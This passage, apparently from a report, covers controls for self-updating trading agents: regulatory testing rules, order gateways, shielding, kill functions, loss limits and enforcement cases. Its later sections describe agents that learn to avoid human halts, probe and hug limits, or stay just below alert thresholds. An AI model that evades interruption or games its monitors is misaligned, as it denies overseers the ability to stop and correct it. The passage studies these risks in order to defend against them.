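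On the terminal tasks, where replay was impossible, the program judged each edit by whether the failure stopped in the next three sessions, and it rejected none. A trading firm that judges an update by a few days of live results is using much the same method. In one run, every rule passed individually, yet the agent went from slightly better than the unmodified one to slightly worse as the number of rules grew from 13 to 70. The firm therefore has to retest all the accepted edits together, and it should be able to delete old ones.

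### What the trading rules require

EU and UK trading rules already require several of these stages. The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, now publishes the text in its handbook as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

Before a firm first uses an algorithm or substantially updates it, Article 5 requires the firm to set out how it tests the algorithm and to get authorisation from a person chosen by senior management. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. Article 6 adds a technical test against the trading venue's system, and Article 7 requires a test environment separate from live trading. Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's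 positions and the number of venues. A trial at a tenth of the usual size is a strict version of these limits.

Once the algorithm is trading, Article 9 requires a yearly validation report. The risk function writes it, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. Article 11 requires a designated person to review any material change to the live system before it is made, and to review larger changes in more depth.

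Article 5 also requires a record of who made each material change and who approved it. The rule is written for changes made by people. When a self-updating agent changes itself, the firm should record the person responsible for the updater, and every material change should have a named approver.

Retraining is one of six types of change after which ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting. Applied to a self-updating agent, the list might look like this:

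| ESMA's type of change | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | An update alters how the agent sizes its positions |
| Execution | The order program splits large orders differently |
| Scope | The agent starts trading a new contract |
| Risk controls | The firm raises a position cap |
| Outside suppliers | A vendor replaces the language model |
| Adaptive capabilities | The firm retrains the network |

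The last row covers the quarterly candidate. The first could cover almost any nightly update.

### Guidance for banks' models

In the UK, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has separate guidance on models of all kinds for banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. The PRA issued this guidance, supervisory statement SS1/23, in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. The PRA expects these banks to take account of dynamic recalibration, in which a model re-estimates itself automatically, when they validate and monitor their models. One approval at launch is therefore not enough for a model that keeps changing. But SS1/23 sets no numerical limit on how much a model can change, and it does not apply to hedge funds.

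US guidance has become less specific about the newest systems. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, with the OCC and the FDIC, replacing guidance from 2011. The Fed expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the OCC's bulletin as saying that generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are novel and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI remain within its scope, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

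It is unclear whether the guidance covers a trading agent that learns by reinforcement. The agent generates no text, but it pursues a goal through its own decisions, so a bank could argue either way. Weak controls would be unacceptable even if the agent fell outside the guidance. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) explains that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will do so if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also plan to ask the industry for information about generative and agentic AI, but had not yet done so when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

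### Can an agent that never stops learning be retested?

Article 11 bars an agent from making a material change on its own, because the change would skip the required review. Continuous learning can therefore comply only if every unreviewed update is immaterial, which is the reason for approving a range of updates in advance.

Medical regulators have gone further with this idea. A 2022 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In final guidance from December 2024, the FDA asked makers of AI devices to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, though any change outside the plan may need one.

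A trading firm could write the same kind of plan for its updater, with permitted settings, nightly tests and a rule that rejects any update that fails. But the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before anybody relies on it, while RTS 6 provides no such review, so the firm would be approving its own plan. A medical device's accuracy is also easier to verify, because doctors can usually establish later whether a scan showed a tumour, whereas the firm may not be able to tell from years of profits whether an update was an improvement.

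The cleaner solution is to separate learning from trading. One copy of the agent learns every night in the test environment, and the firm puts a frozen version into live trading only after a review, perhaps every quarter. The main drawback is delay. If average daily profit declines at the $160 a day assumed earlier, a version that is 32 days old on average earns about $5,000 a day less, an eighth of its normal profit. This estimate assumes that nightly updates would have tracked the market perfectly, which they cannot do from such noisy data. For a slow futures strategy, the delay seems a reasonable trade-off for knowing which version is trading, but a market maker that has to adjust within minutes would find it much harder to accept.

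### Two Sigma and the parameters nobody guarded

None of these tests helps if someone can alter a model after it has passed. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled such a case with Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment firm. According to the SEC, employees had recognised by March 2019 that the firm's investment models were vulnerable because many staff could edit the database that held some of the models' parameters. The firm did not fix the problem until August 2023.

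In the meantime, one Two Sigma employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they would have, and others about $165 million less. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

A person, not an algorithm, changed these models, and they may well have passed their original tests. The failure was in access control and record-keeping. For a model that stays fixed between releases, comparing the live parameters with the approved ones every night would probably have exposed the first change within a day. A self-updating agent's parameters are supposed to change every night, so that comparison would always raise an alarm. Instead, the firm has to rerun the approved updater on a separate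 machine, using yesterday's parameters and the logged data, and check that the result matches the version about to trade. If it doesn't, the agent keeps yesterday's version until somebody can explain the difference.

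## Order and position limits that the agent cannot change

An agent that has passed all its tests can still send a bad order, because its next update may be faulty or a data feed may fail. The last protection before the exchange is a gateway, a separate program that checks every order against fixed limits and rejects any that break them. It applies the same limits whether the order comes from the validated version of the agent, a recent update or a tampered version.

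### The checks between the agent and the exchange

An order from the example agent might meet these checks in turn. (The limits are illustrative, and one bond futures contract is worth $100,000.)

| Check | Example limit | Fault it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 1% of the last traded price | A badly wrong price |
| Maximum order value | $5 million | An order too large in dollars |
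| Maximum order volume | 60 contracts | An order too large in contracts |
| Message limit | 60 messages a minute | A loop that keeps placing and cancelling orders |
| Limit on repeated execution | One full run a day | A strategy that runs twice |
| Position limit | 1.5 times the usual position | Acceptable orders that add up to too much |
| Credit limit | $12 million in deposits at the broker | Positions the firm could not fund |

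The value and volume limits are not redundant, because the gateway needs a price to calculate an order's value. If the price feed fails, the value check fails too, but the volume check still works.

A price collar needs a second reference price. If the agent may pay up to 1% more than the last trade price, and its own purchases set that price, ten purchases could raise the price by more than 10%. A second collar around the previous day's close would stop this.

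The position check has to count orders that the exchange has not yet filled:

current position + unfilled purchases + new purchase ≤ limit

Suppose the agent holds $58 million of bond futures against a limit of $60 million, and sends three buy orders for $2 million each before any of them fills. If the gateway checks each order against only the current position, all three pass and the agent can end up with $64 million.

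Article 15 of RTS 6 requires the first five checks, along with limits on market and credit risk. Firms must also include every order in the calculations as soon as they send it. When a strategy reaches its limit on repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. Article 17 adds limits on long, short and total strategy positions in derivatives, but these are checked after the trade. Checking positions before the trade as well is safer.

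The UK text of Article 15 had not changed by June 2026, when the FCA's Handbook still dated it 1 January 2021. The FCA's August 2025 review of trading firms' controls introduced no new rules, according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*.

The US counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires brokers and dealers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule covers securities, so its checks would apply to an agent trading US shares but not to the example agent's bond and oil futures.

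The rule requires the financial controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so neither a hedge fund that trades through a broker nor the fund's agent can loosen the broker's limits. Those limits are a useful second barrier if the fund's own gateway fails.

### Who can override a limit

ESMA's February briefing separates hard blocks, which firms must have, from soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A hard block stops the order. Traders may not override it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly. Any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance functions. A soft block has a lower threshold and only warns the trader, who can go ahead after actively confirming the order, for example by entering it again.

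A soft block does nothing if the agent can confirm its own orders, so the warning has to go to a person and the order has to wait for that person's approval. The example agent trades once a day, so the firm can let an order lapse if nobody approves it within ten minutes. A market-making agent cannot wait that long, so it may need a rule that automatically reduces its permitted order size after a warning.

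ESMA also suggests writing hard limits into the algorithm's code where possible. If an agent can edit its own code, I think the only copy of the limits should not be there. A copy inside the agent can keep it from sending orders that the gateway would reject, but the binding limit should be in the gateway, on a separate machine. The agent's account should only be able to send orders to the gateway and read the replies. Only the gateway should hold the login for the exchange, so that the agent cannot reach the exchange any other way.

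Article 18 of RTS 6 requires firms to restrict who has critical access to their systems and to monitor that access. A firm can also compare the live limits with the approved ones every night. Unlike the agent's parameters, the limits should never change without approval, so any difference is a reason for alarm.

Sometimes a limit blocks an order the firm needs. Suppose the firm allows the agent to trade at most $15 million of any one contract per evening. If volatility doubles and the fixed scaling rule requires the agent to sell $30 million of bond futures, the sale will take two evenings. Article 15 allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, and only after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The agent should not be involved in that decision.

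### Why the firm has to check totals

Suppose the agent holds its usual $40 million of bond futures, and a faulty update makes it want $85 million. The $5 million limit on single orders does little to stop it, because there are many ways to split up the other $45 million:

| How the agent splits the purchase | What stops it |
|---|---|
| 45 orders of $1 million in one evening | The evening limit of $15 million, after 15 orders |
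| $9 million on each of five evenings | The $60 million position limit, on the third evening |
| $15 million in each of three similar bond contracts, over two evenings | Only a limit on all bond futures together |

An agent can exceed a limit by splitting orders even when it isn't trying to evade the limit. Execution programs routinely split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders so that it moves the price less. ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to both, and to check the running total of the child orders. Checking the total catches programs that repeat orders by mistake. For example, if confirmations arrive late, a program buying $10 million in slices of $1 million may treat the order as unfilled and start again, so that its total exceeds the limit even though every slice is within it.

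The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London broker-dealer, describes an order that was split carelessly. In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, reached the closing auction without a matching sale. It pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

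A program that automatically splits rejected orders could make the same mistake. After a rejection, the gateway should recheck the whole trade, including any orders meant to offset the rejected one.

### Citigroup, May 2022

A much larger error at the same company shows the risk of applying most checks to single orders. No learning agent was involved, but the gateway's job would have been the same. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares on the morning of 2 May 2022 typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

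The trader did check the size, but a data feed was down and the system had replaced the missing index price with −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the expected number for a sale of $58 million.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in one box, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that gave the correct remaining total of about $196 billion.

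| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Later controls suspended them during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained available to execute | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after submitting it, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

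The main missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Each order had a hard limit of $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders could have reached $698 billion. The New York desk had used a hard block on basket value since 2013. London had only a soft block, set at $100 million, and it produced a warning that the basket's value was unavailable because market data was missing. A check should block the order when it cannot calculate the value it is meant to limit.

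Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. The FCA found that the original 5% threshold would have suspended more orders. A firm can avoid this oversight by giving every temporary increase an expiry date.

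Citigroup fixed these gaps within two weeks. It added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and restored the 5% threshold. The basket limit is still 69 times the size of the intended trade, so it would stop a disaster but could still let expensive mistakes through. An agent with a narrower job can have much tighter limits.

The blocks that did work removed 58 orders but let the others continue, so the remaining basket no longer matched the index it was supposed to track. If the example agent buys bonds to hedge another position, blocking only the bond order leaves that position unhedged. The gateway should therefore check the agent's whole target portfolio first, and reject it or scale it down as a unit.

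### What a learning agent does with a limit

An agent whose reward favours larger positions may aim for its position limit, whereas a human trader usually stays well below it. The agent can find the limit by trial and error without being told, because orders that would exceed it don't go through.

If the example agent spends the whole year at 1.5 times its usual positions, its expected shortfall is about $2.1 million instead of $1.4 million. The firm should therefore choose a limit that it could accept every day.

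Rejecting part of an order can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose the agent requests $85 million of bond futures, the gateway limits it to $60 million, and the price then falls by 5%. The firm loses $3 million. If the training data records the agent's action as $85 million, the agent learns that an $85 million position loses $3 million, when it would really lose $4.25 million. Every request above $60 million appears to have the same result, so the agent has no reason to stop making them. If the firm later raises the limit to $80 million, the agent may immediately take an $80 million position.

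The simplest remedy is to train the agent on the position it actually held and log the requested position separately. Penalizing rejected orders in the reward might reduce their number, but it would also teach the agent exactly where the limit is.

The separate log is useful because repeated near-breaches are an early sign of policy drift. Suppose the validated version used more than 90% of its position limit on 2% of days in its tests. If days were independent, the chance of three or more such days in 20 would be about 0.7%. Positions usually last for several days, so the firm should set the actual threshold using simulations that preserve those runs. It should also record the positions the agent requests, as well as those it gets, so that it can distinguish an agent that requests $85 million every day from one that requests exactly $60 million.

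ESMA similarly recommends that repeated triggers of a soft block alert the staff who monitor trading in real time. It also expects firms to record how often each control is triggered. For a learning agent, a fall in that number can be misleading, because the agent may have learned to stay just below the threshold.

Limits need occasional adjustment, and a learning agent can influence those adjustments too. ESMA tells firms to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, specifically including those from reinforcement learning. Past orders are therefore a poor basis for the limits. Suppose a firm sets the maximum order each month at 1.5 times the previous month's average, and the agent always trades at the maximum. After six months, the limit is more than 11 times its original level. ESMA considers it good practice to update limits during the day as market conditions change,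 but the update rule should use market data such as volatility and other traders' volume, with a fixed ceiling that only people can raise.

### Shielding

A hard block rejects the agent's order. Shielding, a method from safe reinforcement learning, instead replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before it takes effect. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues published an influential version in 2018.

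The designer supplies a precise safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, which lists everything that could happen after each action. Software then works out the safe set, the situations from which the agent can go on obeying the rule whatever happens next. During use, the shield follows this test:

allow an action only if every outcome in the model stays inside the safe set

If an action fails the check, the shield replaces it with one that passes. Before the agent acts, the shield can also give it a list of safe actions to choose from.

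Looking ahead in this way catches dangers that a position limit misses. Suppose the firm must close its position in an oil contract before the contract expires, and the model assumes that it can always sell at least $5 million a day. The safe set is then:

position ≤ $5 million × trading days left

With four days left, the largest safe position is $20 million. If the agent tries to take a $30 million position, which is within its ordinary position limit, the shield reduces the position to $20 million.

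As long as the shield's model is correct, the agent cannot break the rule, however badly it has learned and whatever its latest update did. This guarantee is much stronger than a penalty's, and it also holds during training. But if buyers will take only $3 million a day, the firm still has $8 million of oil futures when the contract expires. On 20 April 2020, the day before a US crude oil contract expired, its price fell from about $18 a barrel to about −$38. A shield whose model assumed that prices stay above zero would not have protected against that fall.

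Some shields allow a small probability of breaking the rule, because market outcomes are rarely certain. That probability has to be very small for an agent that trades every day. If it is 0.1% a day and days are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a trading year is about 22%.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on tasks such as a simulated car, a water tank and the game Pac-Man, where the designer knows the rules of the environment, but a designer cannot be as certain how a market will behave. The margin check in Saidd's currency-trading system is a simple shield, but the experiments compared different rewards, so they do not show how much the check helped.

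Shields are most useful for rules that depend mainly on the firm's own actions, such as position size, permitted contracts and the number of orders, because the firm can check these almost exactly. Rules about losses depend on a model of prices, which may be wrong when it matters most. In both cases the agent's updater must not be able to change the shield's model, and the shield's orders should still pass through the gateway because the shield's software can also have faults.

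## When and how the agent is halted

The gateway can reject a bad order, but an agent may stay within every limit while it steadily loses money or trades in a way that nobody can explain. The firm then has to decide whether to keep trusting the agent and how much of it to switch off, and it should settle the options in advance.

### A ladder of overrides

The overrides below run from the mildest to the most severe. (The thresholds are illustrative, as are the example agent's other numbers in this section.)

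| Override | What the agent can still do | Evidence that justifies it | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze updates | Trade with its current policy | One alarm from the data, costs or order rate | The monitoring system |
| Restore the validated version | Trade with the last fully tested policy | The live agent's forecasts get worse while the frozen copy's stay good | The risk manager on duty |
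| Cut limits by half | Trade at half size | A drawdown of $10 million, or volatility beyond the tested range | A fixed rule |
| Close positions only | Reduce its positions | A drawdown of $15 million, a $2.5 million loss in one day, or signs of market abuse | A fixed rule for losses, the risk manager for abuse |
| Cancel all orders and block new ones | Nothing | Orders the policy did not choose, or positions that differ from the broker's records | The gateway, or any trader or risk manager |

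A firm should go straight to the override that fits the evidence. If the agent sends the same order 50 times, freezing its updates will not stop the orders, so the firm should block them first and look for the cause afterwards.

A more expensive step needs more evidence. Freezing updates for 20 days costs the example agent about $34,000, even if the updates would have kept up perfectly with the $160-a-day decline assumed earlier. Closing $60 million of positions, staying out for ten days and reopening them costs about $520,000, made up of $120,000 in trading costs at 0.1% each way and $400,000 in missed profit. If a real fault would lose $5 million, closing is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 0.52 / 5, or about 10%. A freeze that would prevent the same loss is worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 0.7%, so a single alarm is enough to justify it.

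Under Article 16 of RTS 6, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. A person can then decide what to do about an agent that trades once a day, but a market-making agent may send thousands of orders before anyone reads the alert. Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. For fast agents, people should therefore set the thresholds in advance and let software act on them.

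It should be easier to tighten an override than to relax it. Any trader on the desk can block the agent's orders without permission, but only the risk function can lift the block. If traders needed permission, one who fears blame for lost profit may wait too long. Hall said that the trading manager will be responsible if an algorithm does harm, which is a good reason to give that manager the power to stop it. The gateway should also stop accepting orders if it loses contact with the monitoring system, because nobody can halt the agent in time if they can't observe it.

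### The kill function

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill function that can cancel some or all of its open orders at once in an emergency, on one venue or on all of them. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. For a self-updating agent, it makes sense to record the agent's version number with each order too. If an update turns out to be faulty, the firm can then cancel only the orders sent by that version.

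ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) requires that a single decision be able to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any subset, immediately. A firm whose London desk has to persuade its New York desk to cancel would therefore fall short, however good its software. The firm does not need one button that cancels every order in every asset class. If it has several trading systems, it may use a mixture of switches and procedures, and it may need to act gradually to avoid disorderly markets.

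To stop an agent, the firm has to block new orders at the gateway first and then cancel the old ones. If the firm only cancels the example agent's orders, the agent's positions will still differ from their targets, so it will send the orders again. The exchange may match some orders before the cancellations arrive, so the firm has to recheck its positions afterwards.

Cancelling all unexecuted orders can also remove protective ones, such as a standing order to sell if the price falls below a set level. The firm can tag protective orders and exclude them from the first cancellation, unless they are part of the fault.

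Article 14 requires a written policy on using the kill function and a yearly test of the wider shutdown arrangements. A useful test measures the time between the decision to halt and the last confirmed order cancellation when the usual decision-maker is away.

### Setting a loss limit

A loss limit should rarely halt an agent whose strategy works, and should halt a failed one before it becomes too expensive. Suppose that profit grows by an average of m a year with a standard deviation of s, and that its changes are independent and normally distributed. The chance that the agent will ever be an amount a below its starting point is:

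chance of ever losing a = exp(−2ma / s²)

To lose $10 million, the agent must first lose $5 million and then another $5 million. If the distribution of returns stays the same, the second loss is as likely as the first. The chance of both is therefore the square of the chance of one, which is why the formula is exponential.

In millions of dollars, the example agent has m = 10 and s² = 100. Its chance of ever hitting a $5 million limit is exp(−1), or about 37%, and its chance of ever hitting a $10 million limit is exp(−2), or about 14%. The firm would halt a perfectly good agent in those cases. An agent with no skill has m = 0, and exp(0) is 1, so it eventually hits any limit at all. That can take many years, so it helps to compare the two agents over the first year:

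| Loss limit, from the start | Working agent, ever | Working agent, first year | Agent with no skill, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 37% | 32% | 62% |
| $10 million | 14% | 9% | 32% |
| $20 million | 2% | 0.4% | 5% |

An agent with no skill is about 3.5 times as likely as a working one to hit the $10 million limit in its first year. If the firm had initially put the chance of no skill at 20%, hitting the limit in that year would raise it to about 47%. That justifies halting the agent and investigating, but it doesn't prove that the strategy has failed.

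A loss limit measured from the starting point becomes looser as the agent makes money. After earning $30 million, the agent could lose $40 million before it hit a $10 million limit. The ladder therefore uses drawdown, but even a working agent will eventually hit any drawdown limit. At full size, the example agent reaches a $10 million drawdown after 2.2 years on average, compared with one year for an agent with no skill. For a $15 million drawdown, the averages are 8 years and 2.25 years. A $5 million limit would be far too tight because the example agent's average drawdown is $5 million.

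Cutting the agent's size before closing it makes the second limit less likely to shut down a working agent. At full size, a working agent has a 37% chance of ever losing another $5 million after the first $10 million. At half size, m falls to 5 and s² to 25, and the chance drops to exp(−2), or 14%. But the agent then takes an average of two years to earn back $10 million instead of one.

The formula holds only while the agent stays the same, and a self-updating agent changes. If its updates double its positions, m and s both double, and the chance of ever hitting the $10 million limit rises from 14% to 37%. The chance also rises to 37% if the agent's skill halves while its risk stays the same, and to 61% if market volatility doubles while average profit stays the same.

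The formula also assumes that losses build up continuously. With one check a day and normally distributed results, the loss exceeds the limit by about $370,000, on average, by the time the firm discovers it. Real prices can jump much further. The strategy described earlier, with frequent small gains and a rare 20% loss, could lose $20 million in one day and exceed both drawdown limits at once. A loss limit can stop a run of bad days, but reducing the size of a one-day loss requires a position limit.

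The separate one-day loss limit of $2.5 million is about four standard deviations of daily results. If those results were normally distributed, a working agent would hit the limit less than once a century. Large losses are more common in actual markets, but one of this size still suggests a fault or a market outside the tested range, and the firm can't safely wait for a trend before halting the agent.

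### Knight Capital and the cost of a late halt

Software faults can cause damage in minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened, with no learning agent involved, at Knight, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

Knight installed new code on its order router in the days before 1 August 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had an old, unused function, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. The function was supposed to stop sending small orders once they had filled the customer's larger one. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders after the larger one was filled.

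The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unintended positions of $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Between 8:01 and the 9:30 market open, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the router in about a second. The main monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

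Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the opening. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then ran the old function as well, and the problem got worse.

This shows a serious risk in the second step of the ladder: restoring an earlier version is safe only if the firm knows that version still works with the systems around it. When unintended orders are going out, the firm should block them before it changes any software. A kill function that only cancelled unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight, because the router kept sending new ones.

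Another trading group at Knight already had the right tool, an automatic shutdown at a loss limit, on some of its strategies. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5.

### Why halting is not automatically safe

When the router stopped, Knight still held $6.65 billion of unwanted long and short positions. Article 14 of RTS 6 requires a firm to have another way to manage its orders and positions in such a case, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

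A badly timed halt can create a new risk. Suppose the example agent is buying $15 million of one bond contract and selling $15 million of a similar one as a hedge. If the firm blocks its orders after the purchase but before the sale, the firm holds $15 million of unhedged bonds, and a 1% fall in bond prices costs it $150,000. A halt also leaves a market maker's hedges out of date, because a market maker has to adjust them all day as customers trade.

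If a "close positions only" rule requires only that every order make some position smaller, the agent can buy back a contract it sold as a hedge and leave the firm more exposed. A better rule also requires that the order not raise the estimated risk of the whole portfolio. The firm can also use a fixed program that shrinks every position by the same proportion, so that the agent does not choose which positions to close.

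The other difficulty is deciding how fast to close positions. Closing $60 million of positions at once in a disorderly market might cost 1%, or $600,000. Closing a fifth immediately and a fifth on each of the next four evenings might cost only $60,000, but price changes in the meantime would add uncertainty with a standard deviation of about $690,000. Paying an extra $540,000 to avoid that uncertainty is poor value if the positions are ordinary. It may be sensible if they resulted from a faulty update, or if the losses could grow much larger.

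The calculation gets worse when other firms are selling the same assets. In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that used quantitative models to buy some shares and short others suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that at least one large fund or trading desk had closed a portfolio very quickly, perhaps because of a margin call or a decision to reduce risk. Its trades moved prices against other firms with similar positions, and the losses put pressure on them too.

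Using detailed trading data, Khandani and Lo (2011) later estimated that funds had been reducing positions throughout July. They identified a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. A simple market-making strategy they simulated lost heavily that week but made money before and after, which suggests that real market makers withdrew from 8 August, when other firms most needed somebody to trade with. The funds' actual trades are secret, so this account is a reconstruction from simulated portfolios, but it fits the pattern of the losses well. Many of these strategies rebounded sharply on 10 August, so a fund that closed its positions the day before made a temporary loss permanent.

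Loss limits can spread selling from firm to firm. Suppose ten firms run similar agents with $10 million limits, and their losses so far are $10 million, $9.5 million, $9 million and so on down to $5.5 million. The first firm hits its limit and sells. If each forced sale costs every remaining firm $600,000, the second firm hits its limit too, then the third, and eventually all ten. If each sale costs the others only $400,000, the second firm's loss reaches $9.9 million, so it doesn't have to sell and the chain stops.

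A firm can make such a chain less likely by cutting positions in stages and selling more slowly. This protects other firms as much as the firm itself, but it is hard to do when a broker demands cash. The danger is current. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields.

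### What a halted agent learns

A learning agent may learn the wrong lesson from being halted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. The robot learns to stay inside, even though its owner wanted it to go out, because it learns from the shutdowns as if they were part of the task.

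Suppose a strategy in oil futures earns the example agent $10,000 a day and one in bonds earns $6,000. If the risk manager halts oil trading on half of all days and the agent gets zero reward on those days, oil appears to earn an average of $5,000 a day, so the agent moves into bonds even though the firm never decided that it should.

Halts can also bias the agent towards the positions that trigger them. If a position would have lost $3 million but people always step in when it has lost $1 million, the agent learns that the position risks only $1 million and may take more positions like it. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that learn neither to avoid halts nor to seek them.

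Their approach treats a halt as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, so that the task itself stays the same:

policy in use = θ × I × halt policy + (1 − θ × I) × agent's own policy

Here I is the probability that the situation calls for a halt, θ is the probability that a requested halt takes effect, and the halt policy might be "close all positions". An agent is safely interruptible if it still eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody ever halted it again.

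Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, the method in the collusion experiments, does. Sarsa, a close relative, does not. They differ in the value towards which each update moves:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose today's reward is zero and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Tomorrow the agent could keep its position, which it values at $100,000, but the firm forces it to close at a value of −$20,000. Q-learning credits today's order with $95,000, as if the halt had not happened. Sarsa credits it with −$19,000, so the agent learns to avoid orders that lead to halts. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change to Sarsa. Their update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the halt imposed.

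The result is of limited use for trading. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of situations that the agent can visit repeatedly, with fixed probabilities. They also require θ to start below 1 and approach it only gradually, because an agent that people always halt in some situation never learns what to do there. In one of the paper's schedules, a halt fails with probability c / ln(t) after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, a halt would still fail 18% of the time after a year of daily steps. No firm could accept that in live trading, so the agent has to explore those situations in a simulator.

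Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily have this property. The example agent uses such a method, as do many of the reinforcement-learning systems in the trading literature. The firm therefore cannot assume that halts don't affect what its agent learns, and has to manage the training data itself.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories (here, the days with halts) is likely to introduce its own bias. Halts tend to happen on bad days. If the agent follows the strategy with the rare 20% loss, and the firm halts it on each day of that loss and deletes those days, the remaining data shows a steady gain of 0.1% a day with no risk.

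Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarises the idea as a rough rule of updating the agent after a halt as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. The agent then learns nothing from the interruption. But if the rule were applied to the whole trading day, the agent would also learn nothing from any loss its own trades caused before the halt.

The example agent's orders are too small to move prices much, so the firm can use a better method. It keeps every result up to the moment of the halt. For the period after the halt, it calculates what the agent's intended positions would have earned at actual market prices, less estimated costs, and trains on that figure. The position that people closed at a $1 million loss is therefore recorded with the $3 million it would have lost. The firm must always pair intended positions with simulated profit and actual positions with actual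 profit. This method is less reliable for an agent whose orders move prices, because prices after the halt might have been different if it had kept trading.

An agent built on a language model can carry the same bias in its notes. If it writes "the desk stopped me when I traded oil" and retrieves the note next month, it may avoid oil without any change to its weights. The firm should therefore record halts in its own log, outside the agent's memory.

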